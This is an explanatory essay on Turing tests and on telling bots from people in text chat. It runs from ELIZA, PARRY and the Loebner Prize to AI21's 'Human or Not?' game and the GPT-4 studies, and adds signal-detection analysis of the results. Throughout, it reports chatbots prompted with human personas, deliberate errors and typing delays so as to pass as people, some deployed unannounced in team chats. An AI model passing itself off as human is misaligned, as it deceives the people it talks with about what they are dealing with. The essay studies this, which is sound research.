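# Telling a bot from a person in text conversation, and how not knowing changes what the conversation is worth

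## Two questions and how each is measured

In a text conversation, each party knows the other almost entirely through the words on the screen. Suppose someone tells a stranger in a chat window that their landlord is selling the flat and an old friend has stopped answering messages. A minute later, the stranger replies that this sounds exhausting, and that losing touch with a friend must make the business with the flat harder to bear. The stranger could be a person or a chatbot (a program that holds conversations in writing).

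The first question is whether the person with the bad week can tell if a human or a program replied. The second is whether knowing this changes what the reply is worth to them. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. Someone may have no idea whether a program wrote the reply and not mind either way. Someone else may feel better for an hour, then learn that a program wrote it and feel cheated.

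Researchers have mostly studied the two questions separately. Computer scientists and cognitive scientists measure detection, usually with some version of the Turing test, in which a person questions a hidden partner and judges whether it is human. Psychologists measure a conversation's worth, usually by giving people a message, telling them something true or false about its author, and asking how it made them feel. Because these measures differ, readers can easily mistake a figure that answers one question for an answer to the other.

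### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game that people could play. The first version has only human players. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but this helps little because the man can also claim to be the woman. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal who they are.

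Turing then lets a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before, so the original test compares two error rates. The paper is less clear about whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or just a human, and scholars still disagree. Nearly everyone who has run the test has asked the interrogator to tell a human from a machine.

The machine's task is to answer as a person would, including a person's failings. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes on purpose, because the interrogator could otherwise identify it by its perfect arithmetic.

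In the most quoted passage, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a right identification after five minutes of questioning. Interrogators would then be wrong at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed at random. Many later writers took the 70% and the five minutes as the rules of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats both figures as fixed in the forecast but adjustable in the test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three rival ways of scoring the game that are still in use: the 70% line, doing better than chance at passing for the human, and Turing's own comparison with the man–woman game. A headline that a machine has "passed" therefore means little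 without knowing which one the experimenters used.

### One hidden partner or two

Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", and researchers still use the word. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human witness and one machine witness and says which is the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human.

Turing described both. His 1950 paper mentions a version with one player left out, which he likened to an oral examination. In a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he replaced the interrogator with a jury. The jury judges many times, sometimes with a real man in place of the machine, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing also saw that jurors afraid of the embarrassment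 of being fooled might say "machine" every time without proper thought.

The three-party test removes that option, because exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine and the interrogator knows it. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report the first pass in this format. They give another reason to think it is harder for the machine, which is that the interrogator can compare it with a real person, while a two-party interrogator has only a mental picture of how people write. They score the test by the win rate, the share of rounds in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Interrogators who cannot tell the witnesses apart will produce a win rate of about 50%, but so will interrogators who are not trying. Jones and Bergen therefore also tested ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, reasoning that attentive interrogators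 should catch it more often than not.

It is hard to tell how much the format matters. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested the same small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both formats, with a persona prompt telling it to play a human character. With one chat window, 18 of 41 people (44%) recognised it as a machine. With two windows, 22 of 31 (71%) picked correctly. The samples are small, and the people with two windows also had five minutes instead of two and could earn a bonus for a right answer. A more serious problem with the 44% is that every partner in the one-window version was a machine, so a participant who called everyone a bot would have scored 100%.

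### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A two-party test therefore needs human witnesses as well as machines, and it needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of bots that the interrogator calls bots, and the false-alarm rate is the share of humans that the interrogator calls bots. If the two rates are equal, at whatever level, the interrogator is performing at chance. For example, an interrogator with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 90% says "bot" nine times in ten whether the witness is a machine or a person.

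Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements of this sort, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formula is based on a model in which each witness leaves the interrogator with a stronger or weaker impression of being a bot. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for bots and one for humans, and the interrogator says "bot" whenever the impression passes some threshold. If the two curves are equally wide, d′ is the distance between their peaks.

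Two hypothetical interrogators could be equally good at telling bots from humans but differ in how readily they accuse. The cautious one catches 50% of the bots and wrongly accuses 16% of the humans, while the suspicious one catches 84% of the bots and wrongly accuses 50% of the humans. Both have a d′ of about 1. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) calls this readiness, or any other standing preference for one answer, the criterion, and measures it separately. For scale, readers in that study who had to spot the AI-written answer in a pair reached a d′ of 1.36 when GPT-4 had written it and 0.77 when the newer GPT-5 had.

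Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a real case at the bottom of the scale in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They put undisclosed AI agents into small teams that worked together by text chat, then had participants mark each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". Participants answered "AI" in 217 of 685 judgements about AI teammates, a hit rate of 31.7%, and in 245 of 887 judgements about human teammates, a false-alarm rate of 27.6%. Both totals include the "not sure" answers, which count as not saying "AI". The z values for the two rates are about −0.48 and −0.59, and the difference, which Yan and colleagues give as 0.117, is too small to distinguish from zero.

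Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of partners who are bots, because each is calculated from one kind of partner only. The chance that an accusation is right does depend on it. Suppose an interrogator with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30% judges 1,000 chats. If half the partners are bots, the interrogator accuses 350 bots and 150 people, and 70% of the accusations are right. If only 50 partners are bots, the same interrogator accuses 35 bots and 285 people, and about 11% are right, although d′ is the same in both cases. A detection figure from a laboratory where half the partners are bots can therefore badly mislead anyone who applies it to a forum where few or most are.

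Judges' beliefs about the base rate also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) used language models as judges and included a sentence stating that about 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from AI. If signal detection theory fits, such a sentence should change how readily a judge answers "AI" but not d′. Human interrogators in a two-party test often have to estimate that percentage themselves.

### Scoring what a reply is worth

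There is no correct answer for how comforting a message was, so researchers ask the recipient to rate it, usually on a numbered scale such as 1 to 7. Three common ratings are helpfulness, closeness to the partner, and feeling heard, which means how far the reply made the recipient feel understood, validated and cared for. These ratings are quick to collect and easy to compare between groups, but they only record how the recipient felt shortly after one exchange. They also don't measure whose support people would choose for themselves. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* makes this criticism of earlier experiments, most of which assigned participants a human or an AI responder. On this view, high ratings for AI replies are of little use if people who have a choice don't choose AI.

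A plain comparison of ratings also can't separate the effect of the source (who or what actually wrote the words) from the effect of the label (what the recipient is told about the writer). Suppose people rate messages from human volunteers above messages from a chatbot that announces itself. The volunteers may have written better messages, or the messages may have been equally good and people liked the volunteers' more because they knew a person had taken the trouble. More data on honest volunteers and honest chatbots won't show which explanation is right, because source and label tend to change together in ordinary life.

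Experimenters separate them by crossing the two. Some recipients get human words, some get AI words, and within each group half read that a human wrote them and half that an AI did. That makes four groups, hence the name 2×2 design. Here are invented averages for feeling heard, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Source: human** | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| **Source: AI** | 5.8 | 5.0 |

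Each column keeps the label the same, and in both columns the AI's words score 0.8 higher. Each row keeps the words the same, and in both rows the AI label lowers the score by 0.8, which is the label effect. The two groups that were told the truth, top left and bottom right, both average 5.0 because these two sizeable differences cancel out. An experimenter who had run only those two groups would have reported that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment with real people in which AI replies scored higher overall, belief in an AI author lowered the scores, and the correctly labelled groups came out level.

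The effect of the label may depend on who wrote the words. If the AI label had lowered the score of the human's words by 0.8 and left the AI's unchanged, the label effect would have to be reported separately for each source. The design also depends on deception, because two of the four groups are told something false about the writer and have to believe it. It works best with fixed texts. In a live chat, someone who thinks a program is answering may write more curtly and give the partner less to respond to, so the label can change the words themselves.

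*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* used the same crossed design to study closeness. Its researchers took the two human-label groups from an earlier study and collected data for the two AI-label groups afterwards, so any difference between the labels could also reflect a difference between the two rounds of data collection.

### What the recipient knows

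Both labels in the 2×2 design are definite, but most messages outside the laboratory have no label. The person with the bad week could be in any of four positions. They might be correctly informed, because a notice above the chat window says that a chatbot answers, and one does. They might be wrongly informed, because the notice says that a trained volunteer answers, but a chatbot does. They might never have been prompted to wonder, and assume that a stranger in a chat window is a person. Or they might be actively unsure, aware that it could be either but unable to tell which.

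It is tempting to lump the last two together, since in neither case does the recipient know. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, kept them apart. They gave people an email and told them that the sender had written it, that AI had generated it, that its origin was uncertain, or nothing on the subject. Someone who is unsure, they reason, should land between the two certain judgements, at a point set by how likely AI seems:

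impression when unsure = (chance of a human × impression if human) + (chance of AI × impression if AI)

In the invented example above, the AI's words score 5.8 when labeled human and 5.0 when labeled AI, so a recipient who thinks a human and an AI are equally likely to have written them should give about 5.4. A recipient who never wonders who wrote them responds as if the chance of AI were zero, without having estimated it.

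Zhu and Molnar take the idea from a study that Molnar and colleagues ran in May 2021, in which observers judged people doing things like dining indoors. When nobody mentioned COVID-19 vaccination, observers rated the behaviour as no riskier than that of people they knew to be vaccinated. Observers were much more critical once the researchers prompted them to consider vaccination status without revealing it.

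People who never wonder whether they are talking to a bot are hard to study, because asking them makes them wonder. Yan and colleagues, who think people presume a human partner until something makes them suspicious, did not tell participants about their AI teammates and asked whether they had suspected a bot only after the chat. A Turing test cannot study people in this state, because its interrogators know from the start that a machine may be present, and in the three-party version they know that one is. Its detection rates therefore describe people who are already on guard. Experiments that label the partner as a human or a bot mostly study people who are sure which it is, rightly or wrongly. When a company or research team lets bots write to people unannounced, it mostly reaches people who never thought to ask, and if they learn the truth later, the conversation is already over.

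## Chatbot contests before language models

Between 1966 and 2014, interrogators sometimes mistook very simple programs for people, and people for programs. Programmers had mostly written the programs' rules and stock sentences by hand, so in several cases we can see exactly what made a program seem human. None of the programs was a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, which learns to write from enormous amounts of text.

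### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, and the computer typed one back. With its best-known set of rules, ELIZA answered roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who often repeats the patient's words as a question.

As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program reads a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Some keywords outrank others, and each comes with templates for cutting up the sentence. One template for "you" fits any sentence that has "me" somewhere after the "you". It divides "It seems that you hate me" into four parts:

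| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seems that | you | hate | me |

The reply rule for this template drops part 1, swaps the pronouns in parts 2 and 4, copies part 3 unchanged and puts a stock phrase in front, which produces "What makes you think I hate you". Nothing in the program represents hatred, and it would copy any other words in part 3 the same way. If the user leaves out "me", the template doesn't match and ELIZA tries others, the last of which matches any sentence containing "you".

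In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "my boyfriend made me come here", and ELIZA repeats the statement with the pronouns changed. Much later, the user types only "Bullies". When ELIZA finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to an earlier statement it has stored. Here it asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend making the user come. A reader could easily mistake this for a therapist making a connection.

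Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought this assumption helped speakers keep a "sense of being heard and understood", which is close to what psychologists now measure as feeling heard. But the speaker supplied the knowledge and insight by attributing them to the partner.

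Some people confided in ELIZA although they knew it was a program. Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The chatbot programmer Richard Wallace tells a second-hand version, on Seton Hill University's website, in which she was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs. Weizenbaum wrote in a 1976 book that even very short contact with the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His daughter Miriam later objected that he had treated the secretary's story as evidence of stupidity and missed that the woman needed to express her feelings.

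This tendency to credit a program with more understanding or feeling than its output justifies is now called the ELIZA effect. People can show it without mistaking the program for a person. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, observed that some users tried to expose ELIZA but many more avoided questions that would confuse it, apparently to preserve the illusion. These accounts are relevant to what a conversation is worth to someone, but hardly to whether people can detect a bot. They are anecdotes, with no comparison group or ratings.

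### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Controlled trials of detection began a few years later at Stanford, where the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with paranoia. PARRY classed each of the interviewer's remarks as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Insults raised its anger score, threats raised its fear score, and its mistrust score rose with them. Friendly and neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY then picked a ready-made sentence that suited the current scores and the topic. When it recognised nothing in a remark, it might ask what the interviewer meant or change the subject.

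*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports the first trial, in which eight psychiatrists each interviewed a hospitalised patient and PARRY by teletype. Nobody told them that either patient might be a program. They rated how paranoid each reply seemed, from 0 to 9, and another 33 psychiatrists did the same from transcripts. Of the 41 judges, 20 gave the human the higher final rating, 15 gave it to PARRY and 6 rated the two equally. The team did not ask which patient was the machine because, in its experience, interviewers who knew about the program tried to catch it out instead of asking about the illness.

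For *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) mailed 100 psychiatrists pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, and told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) identified it correctly. In case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, Colby and Hilf repeated the test with 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right, so both groups did about as well as chance.

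The set-up made it harder to identify the program than in a Turing test. The interviewers didn't know a program was involved, so they asked ordinary clinical questions, and the people reading the transcripts couldn't ask any questions themselves. A member of the team retyped interviewers' misspelled remarks before PARRY received them. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could question it directly.

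A later experiment by Colby cast more doubt on the result. *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter for one of his books, describes RANDOM-PARRY, which replied with sentences picked at random from PARRY's stock. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and Colby sent the transcripts, each paired with a real patient's, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered, only 34 (49%) correctly identified the program. Colby concluded that a test is weak if such a poor model can pass it.

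On the rating scales in the same mailing, however, psychiatrists scored RANDOM-PARRY higher than the patients for failure to understand language, disordered thinking and bizarreness. They seem to have noticed that its answers didn't fit the questions and taken this as a symptom. Weizenbaum parodied the approach by announcing a simulation of infantile autism that ran on a typewriter with no computer attached and never replied.

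### The Loebner Prize

On 8 November 1991, Boston's Computer Museum hosted what the organisers called the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, had founded the contest's annual prize for the most human-like program. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who had been one of the referees, gives a detailed and mostly unflattering account of the day in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

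The organisers knew that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so they gave each witness, human or machine, a single topic and required interrogators to keep to it and avoid "trickery or guile". The ten interrogators had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computing. Equipment failures left two human witnesses instead of four, alongside six programs, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven. The interrogators ranked all eight witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

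The two humans ranked highest on average, but five of the ten interrogators judged the best program, Joseph Weintraub's, to be human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". Two interrogators also judged Colby's entry, which talked about relationship problems, to be human, and one was fooled by a program posing as a seven-year-old.

That makes 8 errors in 60 judgements about programs, a hit rate of 87%. Shieber also counts three cases where an interrogator took a human for a machine, out of 20 judgements, which gives a false-alarm rate of 15%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1, so the interrogators as a group separated programs from people quite well, even though one program fooled half of them. The figure is rough because the judgements were few and not independent. The organisers had told everyone that at least two witnesses were human, and after the equipment failure exactly two were,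 so anyone who followed the instructions and classed a human as a machine also had to class a program as human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases, and that three of the five people who took Weintraub's program for a human had ranked it above at least one of the humans.

Shieber objected mainly to the topic, whimsical conversation, because it is a style in which irrelevant replies are acceptable. When one of the program's remarks happened to fit, the interrogator could take that as a sign of a mind. Shieber called the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after the program whose irrelevant replies had passed for paranoia. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question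 several times, but the rule against trickery prohibited both.

Shieber also doubted that the prize served any purpose. He compared it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer established in 1959 and a team won in 1977. He thought the Kremer prize worked because its goal was clear and just out of reach. Unrestricted conversation was far out of reach in 1991, and by narrowing the test to give programs a chance, the organisers had made it worthwhile for programmers to look for loopholes.

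The restrictions stayed for several years. In 1992, referees checked that interrogators kept to subjects such as abortion, baseball and bad marriages, according to Education Week's *Ed-Tech Policy* (1993), and programs again fooled several interrogators. The organisers allowed open conversation from 1995, and Weintraub won that year too, though winning only meant ranking above the other programs. By 2008, interrogators had five minutes to talk to a person and a program on a split screen. That year's winner, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve interrogators. The contest ended in 2019, and no program had won the larger prizes that Loebner offered for passing as human.

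### People ranked as machines

In 1991, interrogators mistook Cynthia Clay, whose topic was Shakespeare, for a machine more often than any other human witness. At least one of them decided that no human could know that much about him. Researchers call this mistake the confederate effect, after the contest's word for a human witness. At the 2003 contest, two interrogators rated each of the two human witnesses as "definitely a machine".

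For *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, Shah and Henry gave transcripts from that contest to 99 children and adults. Readers identified the winning program, Jabberwock, as a machine in one of its conversations, but they also mistook humans for machines and suspected interrogators as well. In informal trials in the early 1970s, Colby and colleagues had also noticed that ordinary judges couldn't tell a person who joked around or ignored the usual manners of an interview from a program with a poor grasp of language.

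A program's score therefore depends partly on the human witnesses. Suppose interrogators catch 84% of bots and mistake 16% of humans for bots, a d′ of about 2. If the organisers then recruit witnesses who are so terse, facetious or learned that interrogators mistake half of them for bots, d′ falls to about 1, although the program hasn't changed. The effect is more direct in a three-party test, where an odd human makes the interrogator more likely to pick the machine as the human.

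The PARRY trials had a similar weakness. *Validation* reports that only three human patients took part, one of them six times, so most of the comparisons were with the same man. Colby sat with the patients as they typed, and typed for any who couldn't. The way that one patient answered may partly explain why the psychiatrists failed to tell PARRY from the patients.

### Eugene Goostman

Before language models, the best-known claim that a program had passed the Turing test came from an event that Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. Three programmers in Saint Petersburg had created the program, Eugene Goostman, in 2001. It played a 13-year-old boy from Odesa in Ukraine who had a pet guinea pig and whose father was a gynaecologist. Vladimir Veselov, one of the three programmers, explained that a boy of that age is old enough to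 know some things but not everything. The character also gave interrogators a reason to forgive bad English.

Thirty interrogators each tested five programs, talking to each program and a human at the same time. 33% of them judged Goostman to be human. Warwick announced that it had passed the Turing test, because it had beaten the 30% implied by Turing's forecast for five minutes of questioning. He conceded that there had been earlier claims of a pass, but argued that this event involved more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, was independently verified and placed no limits on the conversation.

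Critics replied that Warwick had turned Turing's prediction into a pass mark. Even by that mark, Goostman wasn't the first. Weintraub's program had fooled 50% of its interrogators in 1991, though on a restricted topic, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot had won 59% of 1,334 votes, most of them from the audience, at an Indian festival in 2011. The margin was also thin. Goostman had fooled ten people out of thirty, and if two of those ten had answered differently, the figure would have been 27%. The same program had reached 29% at a similar event in 2012, and the difference between the two results was too small to mark a turning point in computing.

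Other critics looked at how Goostman talked. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and it replied that it couldn't choose right now. When he asked how many legs a camel had, it answered "something between 2 and 4", maybe three. It then gave a millipede two legs, adding that Chernobyl mutants might have five, and answered almost exactly as it had for the camel when asked about an ant. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that an untrained judge could easily mistake the program's wit for the real thing, but that anyone who knew how it worked would find the constant changes of subject obvious and even irritating.

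Aaronson's near-repeated question is much like the tactic that Weintraub suggested for exposing his own program and that the 1991 rules forbade. Interrogators were free to use it in 2014, but the persona made a wrong answer harder to interpret. A wrong answer about a camel's legs is strong evidence that a supposed adult who writes fluent English is a bot. It is weaker evidence when the supposed writer is a boy who may have misunderstood the question or be joking. The interrogator has to decide how much weaker, usually without having met any 13-year-olds from Odesa. Colby had at least compared PARRY with real patients who had the condition it imitated. The equivalent for Goostman would have been to use Ukrainian teenagers writing in English as the human witnesses and let the interrogators ask them the same questions.

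## The "Human or Not?" guessing game of 2023

In mid-April 2023, the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched an online game in which visitors chatted with an unseen partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The bots used large language models instead of prewritten replies. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), the company's paper on the game, reports over 1.5 million players and 10 million conversations in the first month, far more than in any earlier Turing test. AI21 Labs later put the totals at more than two million players and 15 million conversations.

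### How the game worked

The partners took turns sending messages of at most 100 characters. Each had 20 seconds to send a message, so a chat usually ended after four or five messages from each side. People could play without registering, as often as they liked.

Each bot had a persona prompt. Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro, was sassy, bad at maths and never used capital letters. Another character tried to convince his partner that he came from the future and that the partner was in great danger. A third, Moses, recruited people for the journey to the promised land and insisted that he had never had horns. The company ran these characters on several models, including its own Jurassic-2, a Cohere model and OpenAI's GPT-4, which had come out the month before. It also gave some of them local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and had some leave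 the chat if the partner was offensive.

When two people met, each judged the other, so neither had the fixed role of interrogator. They were also free to play for reasons other than guessing correctly. Many pretended to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases that humans typed. The designers had tried to discourage this pretending by not telling players how their human partners had voted.

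### How often players were right

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time when their partner was human and 60% of the time when it was a bot. AI21 Labs gave the same three figures in a summary of the first two million conversations.

These percentages also show roughly how many partners were bots. If the share of bots is p, then 0.60p + 0.73(1 − p) must equal 0.68, which makes p about 38%. Rounding could raise it to 46% at most. Yet Jannai and colleagues write that players knew at least half their chats were with AI. They don't explain the mismatch. Perhaps players abandoned a larger share of chats with bots than with humans before voting.

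The overall score depends on the mix of bots and humans. With 38% bots, a player who voted "human" every time would have scored about 62%, so 68% is less impressive than it sounds. It is also weak support for the researchers' suggestion that the game echoed Turing's forecast of a 70% chance of a correct identification. Turing allowed five minutes, and his interrogators weren't also trying to prove that they were human.

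Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% for bots as not much higher than chance, which would be true if chance were 50%. But players called only 27% of their human partners bots. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have called about 27% of the bots bots as well, and they managed more than twice that. Sensitivity combines the two rates:

d′ = z(60%) − z(27%) ≈ 0.25 − (−0.61) ≈ 0.87

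Players also tended to answer "human". At these rates, they would have answered "bot" in only 43.5% of games if half their partners had been bots. This tendency is enough to explain the gap between 73% correct with humans and 60% with bots, from which AI21 Labs concluded that people found it easier to identify a fellow human. Players with the same ability to tell the two apart (d′) but no preference for either answer would have been right about 67% of the time with both kinds of partner.

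### What players tried

Many players looked for spelling mistakes and slang, which they took as signs of a person. The company had expected this and told many of its bots to make mistakes. In 26,000 chats with bots where spelling came up, players identified the bot 54.7% of the time, below the average of 60%.

Personal questions didn't help either. The bots had made-up life stories, and language models are trained on many real ones. Players who talked to bots about relationships (650,000 conversations) or opinions and preferences (400,000) caught them about as often as other players did. Players who discussed geopolitical conflicts caught 68% of the bots, though only 2,500 conversations touched on the subject.

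For some tactics, Jannai and colleagues give accuracy with both kinds of partner, which is enough to calculate d′:

| What the player did | Bots called bots | Humans called bots | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 60% | 27% | 0.87 |
| Was very polite | 52.2% | 19.1% | 0.93 |
| Discussed social media trends | 55.4% | 20.3% | 0.97 |
| Talked like a chatbot | 54.6% | 19.5% | 0.98 |
| Asked for something a chatbot would refuse | 64.9% | 25.2% | 1.05 |
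| Was rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 23.8% | 1.06 |

Polite players and those who discussed trends correctly identified humans unusually often, mostly because they guessed "human" more often, so they also missed more bots. Rude players did slightly better with both humans and bots, as did players who asked for offensive language or help with something illegal, which many models had been trained to refuse. The differences in d′ are modest, and players chose their own tactics, so the tactics may not explain the differences. Rude players, for example, may have played more often.

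Rudeness also helped people seem human. Partners recognised 86.7% of rude players as people, compared with 69.2% of very polite ones. But a company can also make a bot rude, and players identified only 52.1% of vulgar bots.

Some players exploited the way language models process text. A model reads chunks called tokens, usually whole words or parts of words, and may be unable to identify the letters in them. So players asked their partners to spell words backwards, or typed backwards messages such as "?siht daer uoy naC". Others switched languages. A bot whose character spoke only English might deny understanding the message but still give a fitting answer. Jannai and colleagues report no success rates for these tricks.

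People who imitated bots were mostly bad at it. Partners still guessed that 75.3% of those who used chatbot phrases were human. The players most often mistaken for bots reused replies that real bots had sent them in earlier games. The imitators also helped real bots pass as human, because when a bot wrote something senseless, players often decided that it was a person pretending to be a bot.

### What a suspicion is worth

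In the game, a large share of the partners were bots. On a forum where only 5% of chat partners are bots, someone who judges as well as the game's average player would, in 1,000 chats, correctly label 30 of the 50 bots but also mistake about 257 of the 950 people for bots. Only about one in ten of their accusations would be right.

The suspicion is still of some use, since it raises the chance that the partner is a bot from 5% to about 10%. A "human" verdict lowers it to about 3%. But someone who acts on these verdicts is right about 72% of the time, while someone who assumes every member is a person is right 95% of the time. That assumption never catches a bot, which may make it the worse choice if the bots are after money, because missing a fraud can do far more harm than insulting a stranger.

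A vague sense that a partner is a bot is therefore a reason to ask another question or keep one's bank details private, but poor grounds for an accusation. Other people's suspicions can help. If four people with the game's error rates independently called the same member a bot, they would have about a 56% chance of being right. In practice their verdicts wouldn't be independent, because all four might be reacting to the same stiff politeness.

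The one-in-ten figure may be too pessimistic for ordinary chats, where few people pretend to be bots. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 27% and the hit rate stayed at 60%, about one accusation in four would be right. The share of partners who are bots makes a larger difference. When 80% are bots, the average player's "bot" verdict is right 90% of the time, but their "human" verdict is right only 31% of the time.

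In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones says that people should be much less confident that strangers online are human. Whether this is good advice depends on how common bots are on the forum. When bots were clumsy, a fluent conversation was nearly proof of a person. If bots can converse just as fluently, people can judge only by the share of bots on the forum. On a forum with 5% bots, someone would still be 95% confident that a stranger is human.

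### GPT-4 in two-party tests

Jones and his colleague Benjamin Bergen thought the game's design limited its results. Two minutes left no time for complex questions, and players had to spend some of that time arguing that they were human. The game also had no weak program for comparison, so nobody could tell how many players were careless. Rahimov and colleagues add that the game didn't clearly instruct players to answer as themselves.

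In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), people who had mostly heard of the study's website through social media questioned a single witness for up to five minutes. The witness was a human, ELIZA, or one of 45 combinations of model, settings and prompt. When GPT-4 used one of AI21's published prompts, interrogators judged it human in 21% of 43 games, about as often as ELIZA (22%). With the least successful prompt, they judged GPT-4 human in 6% of games, though there were only 18. With the most successful, they did so in 49.7% of 855 games, compared with 66% for human witnesses.

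The winning prompt described someone young and a bit sassy who typed in lower case, made spelling mistakes, knew little and wasn't really trying to convince anybody. But Jones and Bergen found it by trying dozens of prompts, so some of its score may be due to luck. The volunteers were also unpaid, and some human witnesses pretended to be an AI for fun.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, therefore repeated the test under stricter conditions. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and paid 402 interrogators to judge one witness each. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 both used a lightly revised version of the winning prompt. About 100 interrogators met each kind of witness. The d′ values below follow from the published rates and compare each machine with the human witnesses:

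| Witness | Judged human | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 67% | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.44 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 1.21 |

Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's 54% as a pass because it didn't differ significantly from 50%, while ELIZA's 22% did, which showed that the interrogators could catch a poor program. But this result doesn't mean they couldn't tell GPT-4 from a person. If they had been guessing at random, they would have judged about half of the humans to be human too. They judged 67% of the humans to be human, significantly more than the 54% for GPT-4, so something in the conversations was helping them tell the two apart.

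In a two-party test, the machine has to match the humans' score, whatever that is, rather than 50%. If interrogators recognise every human and take half of the machines for humans, the machine scores 50%, but people and machines are still far from indistinguishable, and every "bot" verdict is correct. If interrogators are so suspicious that they accept only 30% of the humans, a machine that also scores 30% is indistinguishable from a person to them.

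Jones and Bergen raised this stricter standard in 2023 but thought it might be unfair, because the machine has to deceive while a human only has to be honest. That objection is reasonable if the test is meant to measure intelligence, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a person or a bot is answering them, since they can be fooled whether or not the contest was fair. In their later paper on the three-party test, which some newer models passed, Jones and Bergen accept that doing well in a test with one witness shows only that people might easily mistake a machine for a human.

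The interrogators may have done so poorly partly because they relied on style, which the prompt had been written to imitate. Small talk was their most common strategy, and 43% of the reasons they gave concerned style, such as spelling and tone, while only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators who asked about logic or maths were right in 78% of games, but Jones and Bergen point out that this is only a correlation. Those interrogators may have been more skilled in other ways.

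Interrogators could draw opposite conclusions from slow replies. One was 100% confident that GPT-4 was human because it had taken a while to look up Addis Ababa, but the researchers had programmed the machines to wait before replying. Another was 100% confident that a human was an AI, partly because the replies were slow. With ELIZA, more confident interrogators were right more often. This link was weaker with the GPT models, and with human witnesses, more confident interrogators tended to be wrong more often.

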